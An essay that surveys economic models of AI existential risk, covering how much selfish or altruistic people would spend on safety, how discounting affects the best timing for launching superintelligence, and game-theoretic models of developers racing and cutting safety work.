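Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and $10 million is a conventional figure in the United States.

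About 330 million people live in the United States. If an AI catastrophe would kill all of them, reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save 330,000 lives on average, worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million per life. If the benefit came ten years from now and the government discounted it at 7 percent a year, it would still be worth about $1.7 trillion today.

This calculation is only an illustration, and its result depends mostly on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. It doesn't show that anyone knows how to reduce the risk by that much. If a programme reduced it by 0.001 points, the benefit would be about 17 billion dollars. If the danger were 50 years away, a 0.1-point reduction would be worth about 112 billion dollars at a 7 percent discount rate, and many of the people it protected would not be born yet. The calculation also assumes that each person would pay 10,000 dollars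 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk, ten times what they would pay to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk.

Shulman and Thornley made a more cautious calculation, covering AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear wars together. They counted only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, so an American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in one. At 7 million dollars a life, they valued cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points at 1.27 trillion dollars, or 646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years. They expected a programme costing less than 400 billion to achieve this. Americans already alive would get about 80 percent of the years of life saved, so the programme's benefits would exceed its cost even counting only them.

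Shulman and Thornley base the 0.1 points on judgment rather than measurement. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. Most of the money would go to biodefence, with at most 10 billion dollars for AI. But with the figures from the illustration, 10 billion dollars of AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by only about six in a million.

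### How much would selfish people spend?

Valuing each life at a fixed dollar amount stops making sense for larger risks. At 10 million dollars a life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each American. That is more than the country's yearly gross domestic product (GDP), about 85,000 dollars per person. Jones (2025) therefore built a model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* in which each further dollar people give up hurts more than the last.

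In the model, a typical person cares only about her own life. For ten years she and everyone else spend part of their income on reducing the risk from AI. Then either everyone dies or the danger is over. If each person spends x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1−φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, N is the number of people, and α sets how effective their spending is. The person should keep spending to reduce the risk until another dollar would benefit her as much through consumption as through a better chance of survival.

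Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, set the initial risk at 1 percent. He assumed that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He valued a life at 10 million dollars, about 180 times an American's yearly consumption, and discounted the future by about 1 percent a year. In his model, the best choice was to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or about 13,400 dollars per American per year, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

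The discount rate has only a moderate effect because the danger is so close. If the person discounts the ten-year wait at 7 percent and nothing else in the model changes, she should still spend about 9.6 percent of GDP. Halving the initial risk lowers the best amount slightly more, to 8.3 percent.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2 percent for the initial risk. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. With his main values for everything else, a risk below about 0.24 percent would justify no spending.

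These results depend on guesses about how much spending reduces risk. In Jones's formula, the last dollar of the 15.8 percent still removes a third as much risk as the first, although by then Americans would be spending more than 4 trillion dollars a year. The first few billion may well reduce risk far more than the formula implies, and the later trillions far less. If so, the best amount would be much lower than 15.8 percent, but rarely zero. I would therefore be cautious about the exact percentages, though not about the conclusion that selfish people could have good reason to pay.

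People would still need a government to organise the spending. A woman who paid 13,400 dollars alone would hardly change her own risk of dying, so she would do better to keep the money and let others pay. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about campaigning for safety, which demands a great deal of the campaigner and mostly benefits other people.

### Is it the best use of the money?

A programme can be worth its cost without being the best way to save lives. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, compared AI safety with other causes, counting only people alive today. He supposed that spending 3 billion dollars would reduce the risk from AI from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives on average, at 375 dollars each, compared with about 4,500 dollars each for the best global health charities.

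Eli Lifland did not think this gap proved much, since his figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. One reader objected that later donations to reducing such risks would probably do 10 to 100 times less good than the first billion dollars, which would raise Lifland's cost per life to between $3,750 and $37,500. Another reader pointed out that the estimate covers a whole century, during which most people now alive will die anyway. A donor who cares only about living people could therefore reasonably choose bednets, even if her government should spend far more on AI safety.

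In *Debating myself*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes that the risks from advanced AI deserve attention even on modest estimates of how many people they affect, because he thinks they are very large and very neglected. He is less sure that people should work on these risks if they are very small.

### What living people's interests leave out

How long a delay is worth accepting depends heavily on how much the distant future is valued. Bostrom's estimate that one percentage point of safety is worth a 10-million-year delay assumes no discounting. If delaying AI postpones everything good that follows it, a constant annual discount rate of 0.1 percent reduces the acceptable delay to about ten years, and a rate of 1 percent reduces it to about one. If only people now alive count, the deaths that would occur during the delay also matter, and Bostrom argued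 in 2026 that the interests of people now alive can favour speed.

Concern for later generations also raises the amount worth spending to reduce AI risk. When Jones included one future generation as large as the present one, the optimal amount rose from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. At a discount rate of 1 percent, everyone who might ever live on Earth counts for roughly as much as one such generation, so even a person who discounts the future has reason to spend much more than a selfish person.

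Without discounting, the amount worth spending to reduce risk could be far larger. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations might cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject this. They think governments could avoid such cuts with little loss of safety, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and further ones add less. For example, if two measures each halve a risk that starts at 1 percent, the first removes half a percentage point and the second removes only a quarter of a point.

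Refuges are an exception. Suppose a bunker could save 1,000 people in a catastrophe that has a 1 percent chance of happening. It would save ten lives on average, worth 100 million dollars. If the survivors could rebuild civilisation, the bunker might be worth vastly more to later generations. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. For example, ten dollars from each American would raise 3.3 billion dollars.

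People who care only about the living also have little reason to treat extinction as a special case, since a war that killed 99 percent of humanity would be almost as bad for them. Alexandrie and Eden describe Derek Parfit's contrary view in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* Parfit held that extinction is far worse because it also prevents every later generation. This disagreement affects which risks to prioritize. Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a century at about 5 percent, but the chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects at only 0.1 percent. He put the chance that AI would destroy those prospects at 10 percent. Giving later generations more weight would therefore move money from preventing nuclear war to AI safety.

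The interests of living people provide no reason to act on dangers that lie centuries away. If the 3.3-trillion-dollar benefit came in 200 years, nobody now alive would receive any of it, and it would be worth about 9 billion dollars today at a discount rate of 3 percent and about 4 million at 7 percent. Some of these distant harms could begin with choices made soon. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian leader who uses AI to keep his ideology in power for as long as civilisation lasts. Most of his victims would not be born for centuries.

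MacAskill, replying to Alexander, called the agreement between the two camps fragile. If progress in AI slowed, people who had joined the cause out of fear for their own lives might leave it. Others might decide that AI could improve their own lives enough to justify the risk, and try to speed up AI development.

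## Does impatience favour building advanced AI sooner or later?

An impatient person wants good things early and bad things late. She has a reason to want advanced AI soon, because it might make people rich and cure their diseases, but also a reason to delay it, because it might kill everyone when it arrives. Which reason is stronger for her depends mainly on what AI would improve and when the improvement would come.

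### A model in which the discount rate makes no difference

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how long a society should use an AI that is both very productive and very dangerous. In his example, the AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction. To keep the model simple, he assumed that all the growth and risk happen at once. If humanity survives, people then live at the new standard forever.

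The discount rate has no effect on the answer, because the loss from extinction and the gain from growth would both extend over every future year. At a discount rate of ρ, a constant level of wellbeing that lasts forever is worth 1/ρ times one year of it. That factor multiplies both the loss and the gain, so it cancels. The size of the population cancels for the same reason.

The answer depends instead on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Jones puts the ratio at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. Another year of AI growth therefore costs 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's, and gains 10 percent of one year's. The society should continue AI growth until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, when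 the cost equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on η, the number in the Ramsey formula that measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. It also measures how much people dislike risks to their consumption, so Jones calls it risk aversion.

| η | Years of AI growth | Consumption afterwards | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
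| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2 percent |

When η is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and a society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When η is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit. If we set an American's wellbeing today at 6, infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, so she has much less to gain from growth than to lose from extinction.

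If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the risk from another year of using the AI is equivalent to losing 12 percent of a year's consumption, and the society should not use the AI at all at any of these values of η. Jones says he made up both risk figures. The model is useful for showing how sensitive the answer is to η and the risk, but not for deciding how much risk to take.

### What changes when AI also prolongs life

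The discount rate no longer cancels out in Jones's richer model, which covers many years. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start, but consumption grows faster if society survives. If it grows by 10 percent a year and η is 2, the highest extinction risk worth taking is 4.9 percent.

If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the highest risk worth taking rises to 29 percent. The ceiling on wellbeing limits the benefit of greater wealth but not of longer life. A lower chance of dying from disease can also be compared directly with a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe, since both are risks of death.

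Impatience has opposite effects in the two cases. The table shows the highest acceptable risk when η is 2 and AI brings unlimited consumption immediately. The discount rate here is pure time preference minus the birth rate, so it can be negative. The first two rows are Jones's results, and the third is calculated from his formula.

| Yearly discount rate | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
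|---|---|---|
| −0.45 percent | 3.1 percent | 91 percent |
| 1 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 percent | 9.5 percent | 21 percent |

An impatient society accepts more risk from AI if the technology only makes people richer. Ordinary growth would eventually make them rich anyway, so AI mostly saves them the wait, which matters little to a patient society. If AI prolongs life, the main benefit is a second century of life that begins a hundred years from now. An impatient society gives that benefit little weight, so it accepts less risk.

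The 91 percent depends partly on Jones's assumption that people keep having children at the same rate while fewer die, which makes the population grow faster forever. If the same number of people are born each year instead, and there is no discounting, doubling their lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50 percent. That figure is still very high because the calculation counts later generations in full. Most people who care about later generations draw the opposite conclusion, but they are usually thinking of AI that would make people richer, or of a danger that would pass if they waited.

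Jones's analysis leaves out the option of waiting. He notes, though, that safety research might lower the risk, in which case a society should delay using AI until the risk stops falling.

### Now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should delay launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, if they care only about those alive today. This is a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Doing nothing is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day.

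He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, they could expect to live around 1,400 years. Launching would then raise their life expectancy if the risk of extinction were below about 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the threshold would be 33 percent.

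Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97 percent risk, although one of his tables is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The figure is the point at which launching now is better than never launching, and launching later may be better than both. It is also based only on the life expectancy of people alive today. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and in a reply to critics he said he would not endorse this person-affecting stance all things considered.

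Discounting makes the now-or-never threshold much lower, because an impatient person puts little value on centuries of extra life and would have to risk the next few decades to get them. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years count as about 33 and 40 expected years count as about 18, so the threshold falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. At the 33 percent rate found in experiments with money, it would be below 10 percent.

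Bostrom also considers people who value an extra decade less the longer they already expect to live. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, even with 10,000 dollars added. Allowing for this makes his model's results somewhat more cautious.

### Why impatience can delay a launch or hasten it

Now suppose that people can choose the launch date, and that the risk falls at a yearly rate s while they work on safety. If s is 0.1, a risk of 50 percent drops to about 45 percent after a year. Let m₀ and q₀ be the yearly death rate and the quality of life before the launch, and let m₁ and q₁ be their values after a successful one. At a discount rate of ρ, a successful launch is worth V = q₁/(ρ+m₁) to each person alive to see it. If the current risk is p, launching now is worth (1−p)V.

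Putting off the launch for a short time has these effects, expressed as yearly rates:

- People go on living as they do now, which is worth q₀.
- The launch becomes safer, which is worth spV.
- Some people die before the launch and the rest benefit later, which costs (ρ+m₀)(1−p)V.

It pays to wait while the value of ordinary life and extra safety is greater than the cost of delay. Setting them equal and solving for p gives the risk at which people should launch:

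p = [(ρ+m₀) − (q₀/q₁)(ρ+m₁)] / (s+ρ+m₀)

This is the threshold in Bostrom's appendix, with the terms rearranged. The waiting time is the logarithm of the ratio of the starting risk to this threshold, divided by s.

The next table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50 percent, with m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1400 and s at 0.1. The figures are calculated from the model and are not results that Bostrom reports.

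| Yearly discount rate | Wait if life after AI is equally good | Wait if life after AI is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 years (risk at launch 19 percent) | 9.3 years (20 percent) |
| 1.5 percent | 10.6 years (17 percent) | 7.8 years (23 percent) |
| 3 percent | 11.6 years (16 percent) | 6.7 years (26 percent) |
| 5 percent | 12.8 years (14 percent) | 5.7 years (28 percent) |

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* agree closely. They assume that the risk falls by exactly 10 percent a year, which makes s about 0.105. With equal quality, the best wait is 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years at a discount rate of 3 percent. With doubled quality, it is 7.7 years at 1.5 percent, 6.7 at 3 percent and 5.7 at 5 percent.

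The formula shows why impatience can favour launching either sooner or later. If life is equally good before and after the launch, q₀/q₁ is 1 and ρ disappears from the top of the fraction. It remains at the bottom, so a higher discount rate lowers the risk at which people should launch, and they wait longer. In this case AI only adds years at the end of life. An impatient person gives those distant years little weight, so she is less willing to risk dying soon to get them.

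If life after the launch is twice as good, every year of delay also deprives her of a year of better life that she could have had almost at once. She now gives less weight to the benefit of a safer launch, because much of it comes in the distant years that she discounts.

Impatience hastens the launch whenever q₁/q₀ is greater than 1 + (m₀−m₁)/s. With the numbers above, this means life after AI must be more than about 24 percent better than life before it. Most people who expect AI to end disease and poverty probably expect a larger improvement than that, so on this model their impatience would be a reason to launch sooner.

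The break-even point is much higher if safety research is slow. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, life after AI must be about 3.4 times as good before impatience favours an earlier launch. Bostrom's tables also fit this pattern. If life after AI is twice as good, safety progress is slow and the starting risk is 80 percent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from about 22 years to 31. When waiting barely reduces the danger, the choice is close to now or never, and impatience always favours caution in a now-or-never choice.

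Even a wonderful future does not justify launching regardless of the risk. At a discount rate of 3 percent and with s at 0.1, people should wait until the risk falls to about 35 percent, even if life afterwards would be infinitely better. They can enjoy that life only if they survive the launch, so making it safer is still worthwhile.

### The old, the young and the last-minute pause

In this model, the risk of dying can have the opposite effect to pure time preference, although economists often treat it as one more reason for discounting. Suppose two people do not discount at all and expect life after AI to be equally good. Under the formula, one whose yearly death rate leaves her 8 years on average should launch at once at a risk of 50 percent, while the other, who can expect 60 years, should wait about 13 years. The effects differ because AI would remove most of the danger of dying of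 old age, which the person closest to dying gains most from removing soon, but would not reduce anyone's impatience.

Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict over when to launch advanced AI. Those who are old, ill or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. Jones likewise finds that poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble on growth, because extra money does them more good.

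A medical advance that did not need superintelligence would have the opposite effect. Bostrom imagines people learning that age-related decline will soon slow by 90 percent. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then put their lives at less risk than waiting ten years does now.

The rate of safety progress may also change as AI develops. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with safety research. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

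The plan works only if people can both start and end the pause. A developer with a lead of a few months cannot pause for long without losing that lead, and Bostrom lists many ways a government-imposed pause could go wrong. For example, development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes.

Present bias could make a pause go on too long. A society might reach its planned launch date, decide "not today", and do the same at every later date. Bostrom thinks that competition would probably prevent this, but that a single dominant developer or an international body could keep postponing the launch.

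He adds that the delay can happen even if everyone is consistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group may have good reasons of its own to wait another few decades.

### What living people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, disputes the premises of Bostrom's analysis rather than its calculations. He doubts that people alive today care only about their own lifespan and comfort. He expects that most people, if asked, would find it outrageous to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

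Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but mainly for those already alive. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they might want an earlier one for hers, so he thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this leaves out anyone who, like him, cares about generations not yet born.

Adding this concern to the model delays the launch considerably. Suppose a person does not discount, and thinks the end of humanity would be as bad as losing her own 1,400 years, in addition to her own death. With a starting risk of 50 percent and s at 0.1, a calculation with the same model gives a wait of about 17.5 years instead of 9.5, and a risk at launch of about 9 percent instead of 19. She does not have to be a longtermist to reach this result, as long as she minds humanity ending about as much as she minds dying.

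It is unclear how many people feel this way. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader cited falling birth rates and politicians' neglect of the distant future as signs that most people care mainly about those now alive. Another replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive then lived happily until they died. Both could be right, since people can think extinction would be terrible and still do little to prevent it.

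The same discussion included a good test of the person-affecting view. If earlier generations had considered only their own interests, they might have risked human extinction for even a slim chance of escaping death, and we might never have been born. Another reader objected that the model treats death as the worst outcome. A few powerful people who controlled superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and including that outcome in the model would lower the risk worth taking.

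Häggström also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the support of a solid majority of the world's people, though he accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision herself. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the patient in his analogy risks only her own life, while whoever launches superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused.

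### If later generations count

Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would weigh delay differently. Births make up for individual deaths, so delay is harmful only because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom cites Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), in which the best time to launch is when safety work raises the chance of success at the same rate as background dangers lower the chance of surviving until launch.

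Suppose these background dangers are 0.1 percent a year, Stern's figure for extinction, and that a successful launch would end them. If AI risk starts at 50 percent and s is 0.1, humanity should wait about 39 years, until AI risk has fallen to 1 percent. This is four times as long as the wait that is best for people now alive.

Impatience can shorten that wait. If life after the launch would be twice as good for everyone, a discount rate of 1 percent a year cuts the wait from 39 years to about 22, and a rate of 3 percent cuts it to about 14. AI has to improve life by only about 1 percent for impatience to favour an earlier launch. This break-even point is far lower than before because the yearly danger of waiting is so small.

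A society that discounts later generations' wellbeing is likely to launch advanced AI sooner than one that gives it full weight. Discounting would have the opposite effect if AI's only benefit were safety from other dangers, which hardly anyone expects. In that case, a discount rate of 3 percent would lengthen the wait from 39 years to 42.

### Does faster progress reduce the total risk?

Even a perfectly patient person might want technology to advance quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run, although it may increase the danger for a while.

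Some dangers come from being at a certain stage of technology, such as being able to make deadly viruses but not to stop them. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 0.5 percent risk of extinction each year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of surviving it is about 61 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is about 78 percent. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because humanity would then face the same risk every year until it died out.

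This argument works only if a safer stage lies ahead, as in the time of perils hypothesis. If the yearly risk never falls far enough, humanity eventually dies out however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect people to give up more for safety as they become richer, so risk could rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich. A less patient society would spend less on safety at any given level of wealth, but in their model progress tends to lower the total risk whatever the discount rate.

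The argument applies less well to AI on its own, because it depends on everything relevant to safety speeding up together. If dangerous technology advances faster while the means of controlling it improve at their old pace, the chance of long-run survival can fall, in one example to zero.

Some dangers also come from introducing a technology, as with the launch in Bostrom's model. If ten experiments each carry a 1 percent risk, the chance of surviving all ten is about 90 percent whether they take ten years or a hundred. If hurry doubles the risk of each one, the chance falls to about 82 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on such dangers is ambiguous, and that speed can do harm if it adds to the risk directly or if policy fails badly enough. Many people who want to slow AI down believe that both conditions hold.

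### Harm that nobody can undo

Uncertainty is another reason for delay. Jones cites a 2024 paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are partly irreversible. Waiting gives a society time to learn how dangerous the technology is before the harm becomes permanent.

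Suppose a technology would bring a benefit of 1 unit a year forever, but has a 20 percent chance of also doing 4 units of harm a year. Five years of research would establish whether it is harmful. If nobody can undo the harm, adopting now brings an expected gain of 0.2 units a year. Waiting for the research, and adopting only if the technology is safe, brings an expected gain of 0.8 units a year from the sixth year on. At an annual discount rate of 3 percent, waiting is worth more than three times as much. Adopting now is better only at rates above about 32 percent.

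If people could stop the harm as soon as they discovered it, they should adopt immediately at any discount rate. They would gain 0.2 units a year on average during the research and lose nothing afterwards. The case for waiting in this example therefore depends entirely on the harm being permanent.

The discount rate matters much more if the harm is slow to appear, as with the chemical plant. If the harm began fifty years after adoption, a society that discounted at 3 percent would adopt at once, even if it knew the technology was harmful. At 2 percent, it would wait for the research.

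In Jones's and Bostrom's models, AI kills people as soon as it is adopted, so even a very impatient person has a strong reason to be careful. If AI did its worst damage decades after people had come to depend on it, as leaded petrol did, an impatient person would have much less reason to be careful.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that adoption should be gradual, and that slower adoption may be better for a technology that promises faster growth if its potential harm grows with its productivity. Companies that do not bear all of the harm adopt such a technology too quickly.

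## Are AI developers impatient, or are they racing?

A developer might release a powerful AI system before she knows how to make it safe because she is impatient, or because she expects a rival to release one first. Even a perfectly patient developer might do it for the second reason. If rivalry is the cause, making developers more patient would not slow them down, but a limit that bound all of them might.

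### How patient rivals end up cutting safety

Suppose two equally capable companies compete to build the first advanced AI. The winner earns 100 units and the loser earns nothing, but if the winner's AI causes a disaster, neither earns anything. A careful company's AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, compared with 20 percent for a company that cuts safety work to save time. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts safety work, it wins four times out of five.

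| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A expects 47.5, B expects 47.5 | A expects 19, B expects 64 |
| **A cuts safety** | A expects 64, B expects 19 | A expects 40, B expects 40 |

A and B each expect more from cutting safety, whatever the other does. So both cut it, each expects 40 instead of 47.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 20 percent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Stein's managers face.

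The table involves no discounting, and adding some would not change the result if all the payoffs came on the same date.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0, it does not care who wins.

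Suppose no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

s = μ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first, each choosing a safety level from 0 (certain disaster if it wins) to 1 (no risk). When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. Here μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in winning the race, n is the number of teams, and e is enmity, or how bad each team considers a rival's victory. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80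 percent. If μ stays at 1 but two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they choose full safety. The model has no discount rate, so impatience plays no part in these results.

Knowing more can make the teams less careful. With two teams and μ and e still at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has to take more risk to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study, similarly found that people chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

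These results depend on how the players rank the outcomes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not in a player's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. A greater danger can also change the ranking. If cutting safety carried a 50 percent risk of disaster in the table above, A would expect 47.5 from staying careful and 40 from cutting safety, as long as B was careful. If B cut safety, A would expect 19 from staying careful and 25 from cutting safety. Each company would then want to be careful only if the other was.

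### When companies can watch each other

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how this problem unfolds over time. Each of two companies advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced company's technology and ends once both have stopped. The companies then keep earning profits from what they have built.

Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a company's profits by 3 percent if the two companies always split the market evenly, but by 8 percent if getting ahead also won customers from the rival. The companies would stop when the monthly risk of disaster reached 3 percent in the first case, but could continue until it reached 8 percent in the second. The discount rate doesn't affect either limit because it cancels out, as it does in Jones's simplest model.

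The companies will respect the upper limit only if each can see immediately that the other has stopped and trusts it to act rationally. If detection is slow, a company that stops first loses customers while the danger continues, so both may keep racing until disaster. If detection is fast enough, they always stop eventually, though each may delay, hoping the other will stop first. If each company strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, both race until disaster even with fairly good monitoring.

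Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous in a model where teams learn how capable they are before making a single choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, companies learn whether a rival has stopped and can respond, and this information can make the race safer.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more companies in the race, more of the industry's resources go to speed, and above a certain number the companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

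Suppose a rival will build AGI anyway, with a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every company loses 100 units. If there is no catastrophe, the winner of the race gains 60 units. A company that stays out expects to lose 50. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only 35. It would join even if joining raised the chance of catastrophe to 60 percent, although it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

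*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter racing. The loss affects every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when they choose their timing. This reasoning is much weaker if one company's restraint can reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one company's decision to stop can lead a rival to stop too, and a greater danger lowers the limit on how far they go.

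Competition can slow companies as well as hurry them. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a company may wait too long because it hopes to learn from a rival's experiments.

### Three explanations for the same speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the reasons for haste. In his scenario, three companies develop AI from the point where it automates software engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists. This takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if they race, compared with 69 months and a 6 percent chance if they follow a common rule that maximises their joint profit. These figures rest on Gan's own assumptions and on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

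Gan measures haste by how much a month's delay must reduce danger before a company will accept the delay. For racing companies, it must lower the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks, by about 8.25 percentage points. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of these points, and another 0.5 arises because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest to be first.

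This result mostly follows from how Gan set up the model, so it is weaker evidence for rivalry than it looks. He assumed the racing speed, then made the contest strong enough to account for whatever the other two causes did not explain.

Under the same formula, the companies could go just as fast without any contest. They would do so if they discounted the future at 2.75 percent a month, or about 39 percent a year, which is close to the median rate in experiments with money. They would also do so at Gan's low discount rate if they thought the chance of catastrophe at full speed was about 12 percent instead of 75 percent.

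Speed alone therefore cannot show why developers hurry. The explanations do predict different behaviour in other situations.

| Why the developer hurries | If she had no rivals | If offered a slowdown that binds everyone | If shown good evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | Still hurries | Resists | Slows down if the harm is near |
| Rivalry | Slows down | Accepts | Slows down if rivals do |
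| Doubt about the danger | Still hurries | Resists | Slows down |

These predictions are only tendencies. Even an impatient developer may welcome a shared slowdown if she thinks AI could kill her within a few years, so her acceptance is better evidence of belief in the danger than of patience. A developer who is behind may refuse a shared slowdown because it would preserve her rivals' lead.

### What developers said and did in 2026

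In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. His answer, which Fudenberg and Koh quote, was "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both answers are consistent with a race, but they are weak evidence for one because neither man had to give anything up to support a hypothetical pause.

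A month later Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing dangerous models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Rivalry explains this condition more easily than impatience or doubt about AI's dangers. A company's lead affects what it loses by waiting, but has no obvious effect on how much it cares about the future or how dangerous it thinks AI is. The condition would also suit a company that simply wanted to keep selling new models. It also removed a possible benefit of the old pledge, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that one company's credible promise to go slower can lead its rivals to slow down, though in Gan's scenario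 they slow only part of the way.

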